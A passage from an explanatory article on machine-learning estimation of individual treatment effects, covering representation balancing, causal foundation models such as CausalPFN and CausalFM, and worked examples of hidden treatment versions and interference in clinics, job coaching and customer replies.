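E₁ is the average squared error in predicting the outcomes of treated people, and E₀ is the same for untreated people. D is the distance between the two groups' representations, σ² reflects noise that no model could predict, and B is a constant that analysts usually can't compute. Analysts can estimate E₁, E₀ and D from data, but not PEHE itself. In a randomised trial, D is zero in principle, and the problem reduces to fitting two ordinary prediction models.

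On 1,000 simulated versions of the IHDP data, Shalit and colleagues measured PEHE for children whom they had left out of training.

| Method | PEHE |
|---|---|
| One linear regression with treatment as an extra input | 5.8 |
| Two linear regressions, one per group | 2.5 |
| Network with two heads, no balance penalty | 0.95 |
| Network with two heads and a balance penalty | 0.76 |

The single regression does badly because it assigns the same effect to everyone. Most of the later improvement came from the flexible network with two heads, and the balance penalty added a smaller gain. The penalty made no visible difference on real job-training data, which Shalit and colleagues attribute to having to test on the randomised part of the data, where the groups were already balanced.

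Balancing can also make predictions worse. In the hospital, the easiest way to make surgical and drug patients look alike is to discard the information about who is frail. D would then be zero, but the network could only compare the raw averages, 6 years against 5.8, and would predict a gain of 0.2 years for everybody. The theorem excludes this case by requiring a representation that loses no information, but a trained network may not meet that requirement. *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2023) studies the resulting error. Balancing also cannot reveal how frail patients would fare on the drug if none of them took it.

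### A model trained on simulated worlds

*Causal foundation models* are trained once and then applied to new datasets, unlike Shalit and colleagues' network, which must be trained afresh on each one. For *CausalPFN*, Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on many simulated studies in which they knew the true treatment effects.

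1. Take a table of data, either one of 337 real public tables or an artificial one.
2. Use some columns as the covariates X, and relabel two other columns as the expected outcomes without and with treatment.
3. Add random noise, in some studies, to produce Y(0) and Y(1).
4. Choose a random function that turns X into a probability of treatment strictly between 0 and 1, and draw W with that probability.
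5. Record Y(1) as the outcome if W = 1, and Y(0) if W = 0.

The network receives the covariates, treatments and recorded outcomes, and a query such as "a person with covariates x, treated". It returns a probability distribution over 1,024 possible ranges for that person's expected outcome. Training raises the probability of the range that contains the true value, which the simulation supplies. To apply the trained network to a real study, an analyst gives it the whole dataset and asks about each person with and without treatment, leaving the network's weights unchanged. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated CATE.

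The simulations build in SUTVA. Step 4 ensures ignorability and positivity, since W depends only on X and a random draw. Step 5 ensures consistency. Each row has one value of Y(1) and one of Y(0), regardless of the other rows, so there is no interference and there are no hidden versions of treatment. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) states that CausalPFN's simulated studies all satisfy SUTVA. The model has therefore never trained on data affected by a second version or a neighbour's treatment, and its uncertainty estimates don't account for either.

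Balazadeh and colleagues tested CausalPFN on 310 simulated tasks from IHDP and two other sources, where it had the best average rank for predicting the CATE, 2.3 against 3.6 for the T-learner. In five marketing trials, using samples of 50,000 customers from the larger ones, it ranked customers about as well as the best conventional method, but it did worse on full tables of around a million rows. Its uncertainty intervals were much too narrow when the test data came from a kind of process absent from its training data. Balazadeh and colleagues corrected this by widening the intervals until they fitted the recorded outcomes.

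Stith and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CausalPFN, gave the conventional methods far more computer time for tuning. The T-learner then ranked slightly ahead of CausalPFN on the job-training benchmark, averaging 1.4 against 1.75. CausalPFN's clearest advantage there was speed, since it took 18 seconds per dataset and the T-learner took half an hour.

Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, found that no causal foundation model was consistently best. Combining an ordinary prediction model with an explicit causal formula often did as well or better. They also devised a test on real data from three randomised trials, using as the "outcome" a variable measured before treatment, such as earnings in the previous period. The treatment can't have changed it, so the true effect is zero for every person.

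However, a model that always predicts effects close to zero will also pass this test. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) introduced the foundation model CausalFM, which had the lowest error in one of the three trials and the second lowest in the other two. But on Stith and colleagues' benchmark, where training does affect earnings, its estimate of the average effect was off by about 95%, and they report that its estimates systematically shrink towards zero. CausalPFN did worse than CausalFM on the zero-effect test but much better on the benchmark, so neither test is enough on its own.

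Some researchers also use simulation to try to estimate the relation between a person's Y(1) and Y(0), which no real data contain. CausalPFN is trained on one expected outcome per query. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (Danisman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on both outcomes of each simulated unit, so that it also learns how the two are related. The spread of individual effects depends on this relation. If both outcomes have a standard deviation of 10, individual effects have a standard deviation of about 14 when the outcomes are uncorrelated, but only 4.5 when their correlation is 0.9.

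Joint training improved the estimates in most of Danisman and colleagues' tests. They expect the estimated correlation to improve with more data, as the data rule out some of the simulated worlds. But two worlds can produce identical records and still differ in this correlation. In that case, the model's answer depends on how often each kind of world appeared in training, so its estimate of the share of patients a drug harms reflects an assumption built into the simulator.

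### Two clinics and one response

Suppose two clinics have the same mixtures of aspirin as the two towns, so that 75% of treated patients get a full-strength tablet at one clinic and 25% at the other. All patients respond identically to the same kind of tablet, and a coin flip decides who gets a tablet. The records contain the clinic, the coin flip and the pain score, but not the kind of tablet.

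With enough data, a T-learner will estimate an effect of 3.25 points at one clinic and 1.75 at the other. Ignorability and positivity hold, and the gap is due entirely to the tablets, but it is easy to mistake for a difference in how the two clinics' patients respond.

A model can wrongly attribute the difference between tablets to a more plausible covariate, such as age. Suppose the records omit the clinic, but 80% of older patients attend the clinic with better tablets and 80% of younger patients attend the other clinic. The model then estimates an effect of 2.95 points for older people and 2.05 for younger ones. A doctor might easily conclude from this that ageing changes how the body handles aspirin.

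None of the usual checks would reveal this error. In new data from the same clinics, treated older patients would still improve more than treated younger ones, so ranking people by predicted effect would appear to work. CausalPFN's correction for overconfidence also relies on recorded outcomes, which the model would predict well. A larger sample would only make the wrong explanation look more certain.

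Acting on these estimates can harm patients. If a health service gives aspirin only where the predicted effect exceeds 2 points, the clinic with poor stock gets none, although its patients would each gain 4 points from fresh tablets. Dropping clinic and age from the model does not solve this. If the clinics were the same size, the model would predict 2.5 points for everyone, which is not the effect of either the fresh or the poor tablets.

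### A rule learned when half were treated

Interference causes a different failure when a model's predictions are used to decide whom to treat. Suppose a town has 100 job seekers and 30 vacancies, and employers are twice as likely to hire someone who has had coaching. Coaching creates no jobs, so each job seeker's chance of being hired depends on how many others are coached.

| Job seekers coached | Chance of a job with coaching | Chance without | Total hired |
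|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 30% | 30 |
| 25 | 48% | 24% | 30 |
| 50 | 40% | 20% | 30 |
| 75 | 34% | 17% | 30 |
| 100 | 30% | n/a | 30 |

The town coaches a random 50 people and trains a model on the results. The model correctly learns that coached people have a 40% chance of getting a job and the others have a 20% chance, so it predicts a gain of 20 points for everybody. A natural rule is to coach anyone whose predicted gain is positive, which means all 100 people. The model predicts that 40 will find work, but only 30 do, the same number as with no coaching. Coaching only the 50 people with the largest predicted gains would not help either, since it would change who gets the jobs but not how many jobs there are.

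Fixed vacancies are an extreme case, and the French counselling programme only partly displaced other job seekers. The reason for the failure is general, though. Every row of the training data came from a town that had coached half its job seekers, so even data from a thousand such towns would contain no information about what happens when a town coaches a different share.

A model can learn about other levels of coverage from a two-stage experiment like the French one if it receives the proportion treated in each area as an input. On a network, this input would come from an exposure mapping, which the analyst still has to choose. *Linear models for causal inference under network interference* (2026) argues that with a linear model, identifying effects under interference reduces to specifying that model correctly. It derives unbiased estimates for fully or partly known networks.

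*Randomization tests for model specification in causal inference under network interference* (2026) develops a test of the specification for experiments, where the investigator knows the probability of every assignment. The test can reject a proposed mechanism, but passing doesn't establish that the mechanism is correct, particularly at treatment levels the experiment never produced.

When people's outcomes affect one another, calculating an average effect from observational data may require summing over an enormous number of combinations of outcomes, even if the model is correct. *Causal inference under interference* (2025) studies when a computer can calculate direct and spillover effects efficiently.

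### When the treatment is a piece of text

Hidden versions of a treatment are almost unavoidable when the treatment is text. Suppose a company wants to know whether polite replies to complaints make customers more likely to stay. Software labels each past reply W = 1 if it is polite and W = 0 if not, and the company trains a model to predict the effect of a polite reply for each kind of customer. But "polite" covers a sincere apology, a stock phrase thanking the customer for waiting, and a courteous refusal.

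Suppose an apology raises any customer's chance of staying by 10 percentage points, and a stock phrase has no effect. Staff apologise in 60% of their polite replies to long-standing customers and 20% of those to new ones, and use the stock phrase in the rest. The model will estimate that politeness raises the chance of staying by 6 points for long-standing customers and 2 points for new ones. The company may conclude that new customers hardly care how it speaks to them, even though an apology would affect both groups equally. The estimates differ because the mix of wordings differs between the groups, as the tablets did between the two clinics.

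Unlike the clinics, which had lost the record of which tablet each patient took, the company has every word of every reply. If each wording counts as its own treatment, consistency is easy to defend, but positivity fails because nearly every wording went to only one customer. The analyst has to group the wordings to learn anything, and each grouping assumes that the differences within a group don't matter to the customer.

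Polite replies may also differ from curt ones in other ways, such as being longer or including a refund more often. If polite replies usually include a refund, the model's estimate of the effect of politeness will include the effect of the refund.

An experiment can remove part of the difficulty. The company could write two versions of one reply that differ only in an opening apology, and randomly choose which to send. The treatment is then a specific sentence, so Y(1) and Y(0) are about as well defined as they were for the names on the fictitious CVs. To learn about politeness in general, the company would have to repeat this with many replies, and the average effect would depend on which replies it chose. If a language model later wrote all the company's polite replies, the mix of wordings would change, and the old estimate might no longer apply.
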